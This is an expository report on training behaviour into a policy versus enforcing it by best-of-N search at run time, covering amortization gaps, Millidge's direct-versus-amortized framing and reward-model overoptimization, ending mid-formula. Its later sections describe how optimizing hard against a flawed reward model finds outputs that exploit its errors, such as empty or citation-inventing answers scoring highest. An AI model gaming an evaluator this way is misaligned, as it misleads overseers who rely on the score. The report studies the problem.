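# Training desired behavior into a policy or enforcing it by search at run time, and how each generalizes

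## Two ways to get the behavior you want

Developers can get an AI system to behave as they want in two broad ways. They can train the behavior in, adjusting a neural network's numerical weights until it produces the wanted output by itself. Or they can leave the network mostly unchanged and add a selection step at run time, in which the system generates several possible outputs, scores them, and returns the highest-scoring one. Many systems do some of both. The choice matters most when a system meets inputs unlike those in its training, because the two methods then depend on different things and can fail in different ways.

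A *policy* is a trained network that maps an input directly to an action or a response. A chatbot that answers in one go is a policy, though a slightly random one, since it can give different answers to the same question. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it was trained on. Inputs beyond the training range are *out-of-distribution*, and a system *generalizes* well if it handles them well.

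### One assistant, built twice

A developer building an assistant to help students with literature reviews wants it to cite only papers that exist, and to admit when it has none to offer. Language models often fail at this. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for references in four academic fields and looked up the citations in three scholarly databases. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% of them had no good match. Many of those were garbled versions of real papers, and under a looser matching rule the range fell to between 9.3% and 23.8%. None of the ten models is near the frontier today, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Web access doesn't remove the problem, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

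The developer's first option is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. She collects, say, five thousand requests for references and writes a good response to each, which either lists real papers or says plainly that the assistant knows of none. Training then adjusts the model's weights until it responds in the same way. When a student asks for sources, the assistant answers once and nothing checks the answer, so any tendency to avoid inventing citations has to come from the weights.

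Her other option leaves the weights as they are. For each request, the model writes 16 candidate answers. The model that supplies the candidates is called the *base policy*. An *evaluator* then scores each candidate, in this case a *reward model*, which is a second network that the developer has trained on human or AI judgments about which answers contain made-up references. The student sees only the highest-scoring answer. This is *best-of-N* sampling, with N equal to 16, and it is about the simplest form of *test-time search*.

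Sampling 16 answers helps only if at least one of them is good. If the base policy gives a good answer one time in ten, the chance of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. At one time in a hundred it is 15%, and at one in a thousand it is under 2%. So this kind of search needs a base policy that can produce high-reward responses by chance, a requirement that *Best-of-Tails* (2026) includes in its description of the method. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls the probability that the base policy gives to good responses *coverage*, and its analysis links coverage to both the quality of the result and the amount of computation required.

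### The same choice in symbols

A notation from Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, covers both builds. Let x be the input, y the output, and f(y; x) a number that measures how bad y is as an answer to x. Search solves a new problem for every x:

y⋆(x) = the y that minimizes f(y; x)

Training fits a single map ŷ(x; θ), with weights θ, across all the inputs the developer expects. A probability distribution p(x) describes those inputs:

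θ⋆ = the θ that minimizes the average of f(ŷ(x; θ); x) over x drawn from p(x)

From then on, the system computes ŷ(x; θ⋆), normally without evaluating f again. In the citation example, f is the negative of the reward model's score. Best-of-16 approximates the first formula by minimizing f over 16 sampled answers instead of all possible answers.

The second approach is *amortized* optimization, in which the developer does the work of finding good answers during training and stores the result in the weights. It is called amortized because the work is spread over many later uses. The term comes from variational inference, a branch of statistics that approximates probability distributions by optimization. Amortization can make finding answers at run time much faster. In one of Amos's examples, a model of handwritten digits, a learned map from problems to answers handled a batch of 1,024 problems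 in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Amortized answers are often somewhat less accurate than answers found by solving each problem from scratch, and researchers call this shortfall the amortization gap.

Developers commonly fit the map in one of two ways. If the developer already has solved examples, she can train the network to reproduce them by minimizing the average squared distance between ŷ(x; θ) and y⋆(x), or a similar measure. Fine-tuning on hand-written responses works this way. Amos finds that this method suits copying known solutions into a faster model but can fail when an input has many right answers, as reading-list requests do. The other method uses no solved examples and adjusts θ directly to lower f. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write responses that a reward model scores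 highly, is close to this.

In practice, developers add a penalty to that second kind of training to keep the policy close to a reference policy. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) gives the typical objective as maximizing E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), where E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, π the policy in training, π_ref the reference policy, KL a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and β the strength of the penalty. The same paper treats a run-time method as an operation T that turns a policy π into a new policy T[π]. This view is useful because, from the outside, best-of-16 also takes in prompts and returns responses. It differs from a trained policy in when the computation happens and whether f is available at that point.

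Distribution shift matters for the second formula because the formula guarantees nothing about an x to which p(x) gives no weight. Amos lists this as an open problem in the field and suggests a partial remedy of measuring the quality of the network's answer and passing the bad cases to a slower solver. The first formula doesn't contain p(x), so search solves the case it is given, however rare that case was in training. This is the basic argument for search under distribution shift, but it assumes that f is still right about that case.

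Best-of-N chooses among finished answers, while *tree search* works move by move. A chess program considers its legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, building a tree of positions. It can rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so it may score the positions at the edge of the tree with a *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state or an action. It then plays the move that leads to the best of these positions.

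*Chain of thought*, the text a model writes to reason before it answers, doesn't fit neatly into either category. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) distinguish parallel scaling, where a model writes many outputs and a selector picks one, from serial scaling, where the model writes a single much longer output. Chain of thought is serial. Like search, it uses computing time on the case at hand, but the policy writes every word and no separate evaluator is needed.

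### Millidge's distinction

The researcher Beren Millidge brought this contrast into discussions of AI safety with a 2022 post, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. In his terms, a direct optimizer uses computing power to work out the best response to each new situation as it arises, as a planner does when it builds a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from problems to solutions and afterwards only evaluates that mapping. Millidge places nearly all of current machine learning in the amortized category, and he thinks the two kinds of system need different safety work.

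Millidge's central prediction is that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior, while an amortized system can go only as far as its network generalizes. The direct optimizer is limited by the time it takes to search an exponentially growing tree. Millidge doubts that present networks generalize accurately very far outside their training data, so he expects an amortized system's behavior on strange inputs to stay near its past behavior and to change fairly predictably as the network grows.

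The same reasoning suggests that an amortized system's capability is limited by its training data. A chess program that searches needs the rules and a great deal of computing, while one that only maps positions to moves would have to see millions of games. Millidge argues that with unlimited computing, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem, whereas an amortized one arrives at the best possible model of its dataset, which may not contain the solution. His example is asking a future language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training data contains no such textbook, so a more faithful model of that data would more faithfully imitate people today guessing what the textbook might contain.

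For a direct optimizer, safety work has to concentrate on the reward function, because the system will maximize it as far as it can. For an amortized optimizer, the dataset matters too. If the data makes unsafe behavior improbable, fitting the data better should make the system safer, and the main remaining danger is that the network generalizes wrongly. Millidge expected the first very capable systems to be hybrids, mostly amortized, but said he was highly uncertain about this. AlphaGo, the Go program, was an earlier hybrid that used learned networks to suggest moves and judge positions inside a search.

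One commenter on Millidge's post objected that "modelling a distribution" doesn't guarantee good behavior, since almost anything can be described that way. The commenter added that shifting the problem to data quality doesn't solve it, because one could simply copy a dataset that showed exactly how a superintelligent system should act, but nobody has that dataset. This seems right, since Millidge's claim depends mostly on the condition that the data makes unsafe outcomes improbable. Another reader doubted that researchers can learn much about unfamiliar inputs from scaling trends measured on familiar ones, which is a fair worry about the predictability claim.

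People also disagreed about whether a system trained as an amortized policy might learn to run a search of its own. If it did, the label "amortized" would be a poor guide to how it acts on new inputs. Millidge had raised this possibility in a postscript, but thought that a fixed number of processing steps per output made powerful internal search difficult. A commenter found that too confident, given how little anyone knows about what networks with this structure can do, and pointed out that language models imitate goal-directed people rather well. The reply was that learned rules of thumb can produce behavior that looks goal-directed without any search. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to settle the question, because its behavior on familiar inputs isn't enough. They have since run such experiments on game-playing systems.

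The most practical reply proposed using the same reward model to train a policy by RLHF and to do rejection sampling, which here means generating many answers and keeping those the reward model scores highly. (For a clean comparison, the RLHF run should omit the penalty for diverging from the reference policy.) Both systems then pursue the same objective, one through training and the other through search at run time, so one can compare how they behave on shifted inputs. The commenter added that poor results could come from the reward model generalizing badly or from optimizing its score too hard, and that telling these apart would require a reference reward model that stays accurate under the shift.

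### Who checks the checker

Search shifts the burden of generalizing from the policy to the evaluator, which is usually a trained network too. Sriraman and Block note that in a few settings a program can compare candidates with a known right answer, but that in the vast majority of real uses it cannot, so a learned reward model is used instead. Their guarantees for best-of-N require that, for the prompt in question, the reward model and the true reward rarely rank two responses drawn from the base policy differently, with a tie under only one of them counted as half a disagreement. Nothing in the theory ensures that the disagreement rate stays low on kinds of prompts absent from the reward model's training data.

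There is direct evidence that a language model may not be able to tell valid citations from invalid ones. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked each of 13 language models to identify the valid entries in a set of a hundred bibliographic entries, half of them valid. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Only one model did better than chance, at 56%, and it did so by rejecting nearly everything, including 88% of the valid entries. The test was probably hard, because the invalid entries came from published papers and had already got past reviewers. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Still, a developer who had used one of them to evaluate her 16 answers would have been selecting almost at random, or worse.

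Naser trained a small classifier that can detect invented citations from surface features such as title length and number of authors, but it works less well on citations from unfamiliar models. Its performance was measured by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random invented citation as more suspect than a random real one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier scored 0.876 on citations from models in its training data. On citations from a model it had never seen, it averaged 0.834, and for the least familiar model, Kimi K2.5, it scored only 0.672. A developer who changed the base policy but kept the old evaluator could incur a drop of that size without noticing.

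An evaluator can be an ordinary program rather than a trained network. Xu and colleagues built one that looks up each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and accepts the citation if it finds a close enough match. They checked samples of its verdicts by hand and found that all 400 accepted citations were valid and 392 of the 400 rejected ones were bad. The program wasn't trained, so it can't fail because a topic differs from its training data, but it does depend on which papers the databases index. The developer also wants each cited paper to be relevant to the sentence that cites it, which the program doesn't check.

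In fine-tuning with RLHF, the policy can still learn the reward model's errors on the training prompts. But the reward model is no longer used after training, so its mistakes on new prompts do no further harm. Search uses the reward model on every new prompt, so its mistakes there can affect the output each time.

### Three things that can fail

Under distribution shift, a bad answer can come from the policy, the evaluator, or a search that never found a good option.

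Citation errors show the policy's role clearly. Naser found that models invented citations more often in structural engineering (50.1%) than in language processing and AI (26.6%), a field that is probably much better represented in training text. All ten models did worse when he asked for "recent" works than for "seminal" ones. Xu and colleagues found that 27.6% of the models' citations to works from 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% for works from 2025. These failures occur where the policy has little training data. They also limit best-of-16, because when the base policy almost never names a real recent paper, the evaluator has almost no valid citations to choose from.

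Machine translation researchers had separated the other two failures some years earlier. A translation network assigns a probability to every possible translation, and a search procedure looks for the most probable one, so the same network both proposes and scores translations. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, uses *search error* for cases where the procedure misses the highest-scoring translation, and *model error* for cases where the network scores a worse translation above a better one. In this report's terms, a model error is an evaluator failure.

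Errors in the search and errors in the model can hide each other. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a slow search that is guaranteed to find the translation the network rates highest, and ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. The usual method, which keeps only the ten most promising partial translations at each step, missed that translation for 57.7% of the sentences, yet it scored 30.3 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. The exact search scored 2.1, and for more than half of the sentences the translation it found was empty. The usual method did better because it often missed the bad translations that the network rated highest. This happened on ordinary news text, with no unusual shift in the inputs.

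If the citation assistant's reward model only penalizes invented references, an empty response gets the highest possible score. Sixteen samples will rarely include an empty response, but a much larger search might well find one.

When the search build gives a bad answer, the developer can often tell which part failed by reading the discarded candidates. If one of the 16 was good, the problem is in the evaluator. If none was, she can sample a few thousand more. If good answers then appear, the search was too small, and if they never do, the problem is in the base policy. The fine-tuned assistant produces a single answer with no score, so she needs some other way to find out that it was wrong.

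## What is lost when a network replaces case-by-case optimization

The size of the amortization gap depends on the network, the problem, and, most of all, how far the input is from the training data.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

The task is to take a number x and return the y that minimizes f(y; x) = (y − x²)². The right answer is x², which gives a loss of zero. A developer amortizes the task by fitting a straight line on values of x spread evenly from 0 to 1. The line with the lowest average loss is y = x − 1/6. Its average loss is 1/180, or about 0.006, and its output is never more than 1/6 from the right answer in that range.

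At x = 3 the line gives 2.83, but the right answer is 9. The squared loss is therefore about 38, nearly 7,000 times the training average, even though no other straight line would have fit the training range better. A parabola would have been right everywhere. A very flexible network could match the parabola from 0 to 1 and still be far off at 3, and we couldn't detect that difference from the loss on the training range.

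Now let the system keep f and use it at run time. It starts from the line's answer and follows the gradient of f downhill, with a step size that halves the error each time:

y ← y − ¼ · 2(y − x²)

At x = 3, each step halves the error, which falls from 6.17 to 0.19 after five steps. The answer is then 8.81 and the loss is about 0.04. Two more steps bring the loss below the line's average loss on the training range, 0 to 1. Inputs farther out need more steps, but not many more, because each step divides the loss by four. The training range affects only where the search starts, and the search works because f is still correct at x = 3.

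### Where the gap comes from

The term *amortization gap* comes from work on *variational autoencoders*, which are pairs of networks trained together on a dataset such as images of handwritten digits. One network, the decoder, turns a short list of numbers z, called a code, into an image. Inference means working backward from an image x to the codes that could have produced it. The result is a probability distribution over codes, the posterior p(z | x), but computing it exactly would require summing over every possible code. Researchers therefore choose a simple family of distributions, typically bell curves that treat each number in the code as independent, and look for the member q closest to the posterior.

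Older methods ran a separate search for each image to find q, an approximation to the posterior. A variational autoencoder instead uses a second network, the encoder, to output the mean and variance of q in a single pass. The score for q is L[q], a lower bound on log p(x), the log probability the model gives the image. The closer q is to the posterior, the tighter the bound.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the total shortfall into two parts:

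log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q\*]) + (L[q\*] − L[q])

Here q is the distribution the encoder outputs, and q\* is the best member of the family for that image. The first bracket is the *approximation gap*, which remains even after a perfect search because the family is too simple to match the posterior. The second bracket is the *amortization gap*, the extra loss from using one shared network instead of optimizing for each image.

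The straight line's loss can be split the same way if a rule prevents y from exceeding 5. At x = 3, even a perfect search then has a loss of (5 − 9)² = 16, which is the approximation gap. The line's loss of 38 is 22 higher, and that difference is the amortization gap.

To measure both parts, Cremer and colleagues trained models on three sets of images and then found q\* by optimizing the mean and variance separately for each image until the score stopped improving. They did this for 1,000 training images in the two easier datasets and 100 in the hardest. They also trained models with a much more flexible family of distributions. The gaps below are in nats, the natural-log counterpart of bits, so a gap of one nat means the bound understates the image's probability by a factor of about 2.7.

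| Images | Approximation gap, simple family | Amortization gap, simple family | Approximation gap, flexible family | Amortization gap, flexible family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Simplified color photographs (CIFAR) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On digits, the approximation and amortization gaps are about equal. On photographs, the hardest of the three datasets, the amortization gap accounts for 72% of the total with the simple family and 96% with the flexible one. The flexible family nearly eliminates the approximation gap on photographs but slightly increases the amortization gap.

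This pattern arises partly because, in an autoencoder, the decoder trains alongside the encoder and can adapt so that its posteriors fit the simple family. Cremer and colleagues found that decoders with zero, two and four hidden layers had approximation gaps of 3.90, 1.83 and 1.63 nats, so a more capable decoder adapts better. An objective fixed in advance can't adapt in this way, so the proportions could be quite different.

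The same team also ran an experiment close to the straight-line example. They froze a decoder trained on digits and fitted a new encoder with no hidden layers, which can compute only linear functions of the image. With the simple family, its amortization gap was 43.22 nats, against an approximation gap of 1.91. The encoder was too limited to represent the answers. Distribution shift played no part, because the gaps were measured on training images.

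### Refining the network's answer

*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) gives a richer family of distributions as the remedy for the approximation gap, and better optimization of each example as the remedy for the amortization gap. The second remedy brings back some search. Amos calls a model *fully amortized* if it never uses the objective f after training, and *semi-amortized* if it does, usually over several rounds, as with the straight line followed by five gradient steps.

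Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, built this into training. The encoder proposes initial settings λ₀ for q. The system then improves them for the image or text at hand with K gradient steps:

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + α∇L(λₖ)

Here α is the step size, and the system uses the final settings. In training, the team computed how the final score depends on the encoder's weights through all K steps. The encoder therefore learns to supply starting points from which a short search ends well, which are not necessarily good answers themselves.

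Kim and colleagues tested the method on artificial sequences from their own generator, so the objective was exactly right. The score was a bound on the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better and a perfect result would be about 19.63. The encoder alone reached 21.77. Twenty gradient steps reached 22.33 from a random start and 20.13 from the encoder's proposal. So a short search from a bad starting point can do worse than a network that does no search, while combining the two closed about three-quarters of the gap between the encoder's score and a perfect one. Kim and colleagues also found that unless they limited the size of the gradients, the model came to rely too heavily on the refinement steps and the encoder's first proposals became poor. A developer who trained a system that way and later switched off the search to save money would be left with a bad policy.

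Plain gradient steps need a well-chosen step size and can be slow. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) replaced them with a learned network that takes the current settings and the gradient of the score at those settings, and outputs improved settings. The system applies this network repeatedly. An ordinary encoder is roughly the special case with one step from a fixed starting point. On digits, the learned updater reached better answers than standard optimizers, and did so faster. It also remained stable for hundreds of steps, though it was trained with only 16. This is slight evidence that a learned improvement rule can keep working for more steps than it was trained on.

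The gains over an ordinary encoder depended on the data. On digits, the negative log-likelihood fell only from 84.14 to 83.84 nats. On a collection of news articles, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts words, fell from 323 to 285. The method requires extra computation for every input.

A better network can also close some of the gap without run-time search. *Recursive Inference for Variational Autoencoders* (2020) describes an encoder that outputs a mixture of several distributions in one pass. On several benchmarks, it did better on test data than existing semi-amortized methods. A fair comparison between search and amortization therefore needs a good amortized network, since a weak one makes search look more useful than it is.

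### Unseen data and larger networks

A larger encoder shrinks the amortization gap on the training images. When Cremer and colleagues widened the encoder's layers from 200 units to 500, the gap on clothing images fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. But a larger encoder also overfitted to the training images and performed worse on held-out ones. The approximation gap stayed about the same on held-out images, so the deterioration came from the encoder.

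Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, argue that an encoder with too much capacity harms the model itself as well as inference. In their tests on digits, a larger encoder raised the total gap on test images from 8.54 to 11.32 nats and lowered the model's log-likelihood by 0.5 to 0.8 nats, depending on the training method. Cremer's team had seen the larger gap but not the damage to the model, which matters because better inference at run time can't repair a badly trained decoder. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) raises the related concern that a large amortization gap during training also pulls the model away from the best fit to the data, so an encoder can evidently be too weak as well as too strong.

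Shu and colleagues recommend making the encoder smoother, so that similar inputs get similar answers, for example by adding random noise to its inputs during training. On digits, this cut the test gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats and improved the model's log-likelihood by about half a nat. On handwritten characters from many alphabets, the gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56 nats, though the log-likelihood still improved. They chose small datasets, where overfitting is likely, so the benefit may be smaller with more data.

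Smoothing probably helps much less outside the training range. Shu's team proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the best noise-trained encoder with unlimited capacity returns a weighted average of the right answers for the training examples, with the nearby examples weighted most. In the straight-line problem, those answers all lie between 0 and 1, so any average of them does too. At x = 3, such a model could output at most 1, for a loss of at least 64, which is worse than the straight line's loss.

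In *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) isolated the encoder's failure on unseen data most directly. They trained an autoencoder on digits for 1,000 passes through the data and saved copies along the way. The later copies did better on training images and worse on test images. To find out which network was responsible, they froze each copy's decoder and retrained its encoder on the test images. This brought inference close to optimal and almost eliminated the decline on test images, so nearly all of the overfitting was in the encoder.

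This result supports search because the objective, which the decoder determines, remained mostly sound on new images, while the network's approximation of its optimum had worsened. But the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, as in the experiments by Cremer's and Shu's teams. The loss measured on unseen data in these studies would probably be larger under a real shift, and the studies did not test whether the decoder would hold up as well under one.

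Zhang and colleagues also compared file size and compression time, using a compressor built from an autoencoder, where better inference gives smaller files. With an ordinary encoder, images of digits took 0.185 bits per pixel. Seven gradient steps on each image reduced that to 0.179 but more than doubled the compression time. Training the encoder partly on images generated by the decoder also gave 0.179, with no extra time per image. For photographs, matching the retrained encoder took eight gradient steps and 46% more time. So a developer who can generate realistic extra inputs for training may get the benefit of a short search without running one on every input. This depends on the generated inputs resembling the ones that later arrive.

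### Costs that more training can't remove

Some losses come from how a network is built. Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, analyzes a case where the exact answer is known. Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method, fits a curve to n measurements and puts an error bar on every prediction. The exact calculation takes time proportional to n³. A neural process is a network that approximates this calculation in time proportional to n. It converts each measurement into a list of features, averages the lists into one summary, and computes the curve and error bars from that summary.

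In the exact method, the width of the error bars depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their values. The network's summary mixes locations and values together, so its error bars change even when only the values change. Young calls this label contamination and derives a bound on it, part of which doesn't shrink as the number of measurements grows. The same pattern appeared in an experiment with a trained network, where the locations were fixed and the values redrawn. As the number of measurements rose from 5 to 1,000, one component of the unwanted variation stayed near 0.21, while the component due to measurement noise fell from 0.015 to 0.0008. This design can't eliminate the problem, but a network that computed its error bars from the locations alone would avoid it.

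The averaging step causes a different loss, which is easier to fix. In one of Young's examples, a pair of measurements at 0.10 and 0.90 has the same summary as a pair at 0.45 and 0.55. The correct remaining variance is 0.30 for the first pair, which is spread out and informative, and 0.94 for the second, which is bunched together. The network gives both pairs the same variance, however long it trains. Averaging the products of features as well as the features themselves keeps the missing information, and with 500 measurements it made the amortization gap 50 times smaller. A third loss comes from the limited length of the summary. This loss shrinks as the summary gets longer, and does so very quickly when the curves are smooth.

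All of this assumes that the data come from a known Gaussian process. Young notes that when tasks vary, the measured values may help identify the kind of task, so removing them from the error-bar calculation could hurt. What happens when the assumption about the data is wrong remains an open question.

### From encoders to policies

The same analysis applies to a policy in reinforcement learning. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, treat the policy network as an amortized optimizer. For a state s, it outputs a distribution π over actions, and training pushes that distribution toward a high value of

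J = E[Q(s, a)] − α · KL(π ‖ prior)

The objective J has the same form as the penalized objective in RLHF, with a value function's estimate Q(s, a) as the reward and a fixed prior as the reference policy. The amortization gap is how much lower J is for the network's output than for the best distribution from the same family in a given state.

The gap for simulated robots was estimated by running extra gradient steps on the policy's output at 100 random states. The gaps were small compared with the objective J and made a negligible difference to how well the finished agents performed. In contrast to the photograph results, this suggests that on the kind of states an agent trains on, a policy network may already be so close to the optimum that search has little to add.

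Search helped during training. An iterative policy, which refined its action distribution five times per time step, matched or beat the ordinary policy on every task. The team attributes most of the benefit to exploration, since the iterative policy could find several promising actions in a given state, while the ordinary policy is limited to a single estimate. The iterative policy also exaggerated the value function's errors more, so the researchers had to make the value estimates more cautious.

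The largest difference appeared when the objective changed. An ordinary policy network doesn't take the objective as an input, so a new objective has no effect on it until someone retrains it. The iterative policy uses the gradient of the objective J at every step. Marino and colleagues trained an iterative policy on a simulated running robot with one kind of value estimate, then switched it to another kind, calculated with a learned model of the robot's movements. Without retraining, it immediately matched the performance of an agent that used the new estimates. Search would give the same advantage to a developer who revises a written rule or a reward model, because the next answer would already reflect the revision.

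### When the target is wrong

Marino's team estimated its gaps with learned value functions and warns that these may be biased. The straight-line example shows how such bias can hide the gap completely. Suppose x² isn't available at run time, so the search has to use a target fitted to the same data with the same kind of line. The search then minimizes (y − (x − 1/6))². At x = 3 it starts at y = 2.83, where this loss and its gradient are already zero, so no number of steps changes the answer. The amortization gap measured with this target would be zero, while the true loss is still 38.

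The theory can therefore show whether a network does worse than case-by-case optimization of a given objective, by how much, and which remedies help. It doesn't address errors in the objective itself. This limitation is fairly mild in an autoencoder, because the decoder defines the objective and the only question is how well the encoder inverts the decoder. The limitation is more serious for the citation assistant. On an unfamiliar topic the reward model may be wrong, and a smaller amortization gap only means that the assistant's answer is closer to what the reward model scores highly.

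## What happens when search relies on an imperfect evaluator

When policy training and run-time search use the same reward model, its errors can affect both. The damage depends on how hard the system optimizes the reward model's score and how accurate that score is for the given prompt.

### One target for both methods

Take the penalized RLHF objective, with the base policy as the reference policy π_ref. For a prompt x, it is

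J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses y drawn from π. The KL divergence is also an average over those responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). Merging the two averages gives

J(π) = −β·E[log π(y|x) − log(π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The product inside the last logarithm is almost a probability distribution, except that its values over all y don't sum to one. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it:

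π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_β)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_β. This *reward-tilted* policy is the base policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

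Suppose one in ten of the citation assistant's answers contains only real papers and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. With β = 0.5, tilting multiplies the weight of the good answers by about 7.4, and the target policy gives a good answer 45% of the time. With β = 0.25, it does so 86% of the time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that with no penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring response. This would happen even with a perfect reward model.

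Korbak's team describes penalized fine-tuning as variational inference, the kind of approximation an encoder performs in an autoencoder. Training moves the network's distribution toward π_β, while run-time methods draw samples that approximate π_β without storing it in weights. On this view, a system can fail because π_β is the wrong target or because the system approximates π_β badly. The amortization gap is a failure of approximation.

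The base policy and the reward model still define the target on an unfamiliar prompt, so search can approximate it there even if training never brought the network close. *Soft best-of-N* draws N responses from the base policy and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) shows that this procedure converges to the target as N grows and that, at any N, it stays at least as close to the base policy as the target does. Ordinary best-of-N is the limit as β shrinks to zero with N fixed. It always picks the highest-scoring response, and only the number of samples keeps it near the base policy.

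### How far best-of-N moves from the base policy

Give each possible response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base policy's responses that score below it. A single sample has a uniformly random rank. The best of N samples has a rank with density N·u^(N−1), so selection multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the selected responses:

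KL = log N + (N − 1)·E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

since the average of log u for the best of N is −1/N. This comes to 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 5.91 nats at N = 1,000, so about sixty times as many samples produce only about three times the divergence.

Many papers had used this formula as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the system draws, because the most it can do is always return the better output. The formula is accurate when the samples are unlikely to include the same response twice, as with long texts. Beirami and colleagues also show that, by the evaluator's scores, best-of-N beats a single sample from the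 base policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% at N = 16.

The factor N·u^(N−1) is never larger than N, so best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely as it was under the base policy. This limit applies both to good responses and to ones the evaluator overrates.

### Overoptimization

As before, one response in ten is good. Now suppose that one in 1,000 contains invented citations but wrongly gets the evaluator's top score, and that the evaluator scores all other responses correctly. Best-of-N returns a response with invented citations whenever at least one of these top-scored responses is among the N samples, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

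| Samples (N) | Returns a response that fools the evaluator | Returns a good response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 80% |
| 44 | 4.3% | 95% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

Past 44 samples, the evaluator's score keeps rising while the answers get worse, a problem called *overoptimization*. A developer who tested the evaluator on random responses would find it right 99.9% of the time and might never see the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also warns that a larger N in best-of-N makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. Planning agents have a version of this problem when they choose actions with inflated value estimates.

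Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest. They then optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

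In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b as coefficients fitted separately for each method, the curves were

best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at a²/(4b), when d = a/(2b). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Gao and his coauthors chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

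Training a policy with reinforcement learning did not protect it from the evaluator's errors. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same result, so equal distances from the base policy don't mean equal amounts of optimization. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty to the training had about the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

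Gao's team attributes the fall in true reward mainly to the reward model being applied outside its training distribution. Independent noise alone wouldn't explain it. If the proxy's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the true reward would keep rising, by half as much as the score. But if longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may go on favoring length well beyond the point where it helps. Optimization therefore creates a distribution shift for the evaluator even when the prompts are familiar, because the highest-scoring responses become less and less like the ones it was trained on.

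*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. So a developer can't avoid overoptimization by leaving out the separate reward model.

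Gao's team had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

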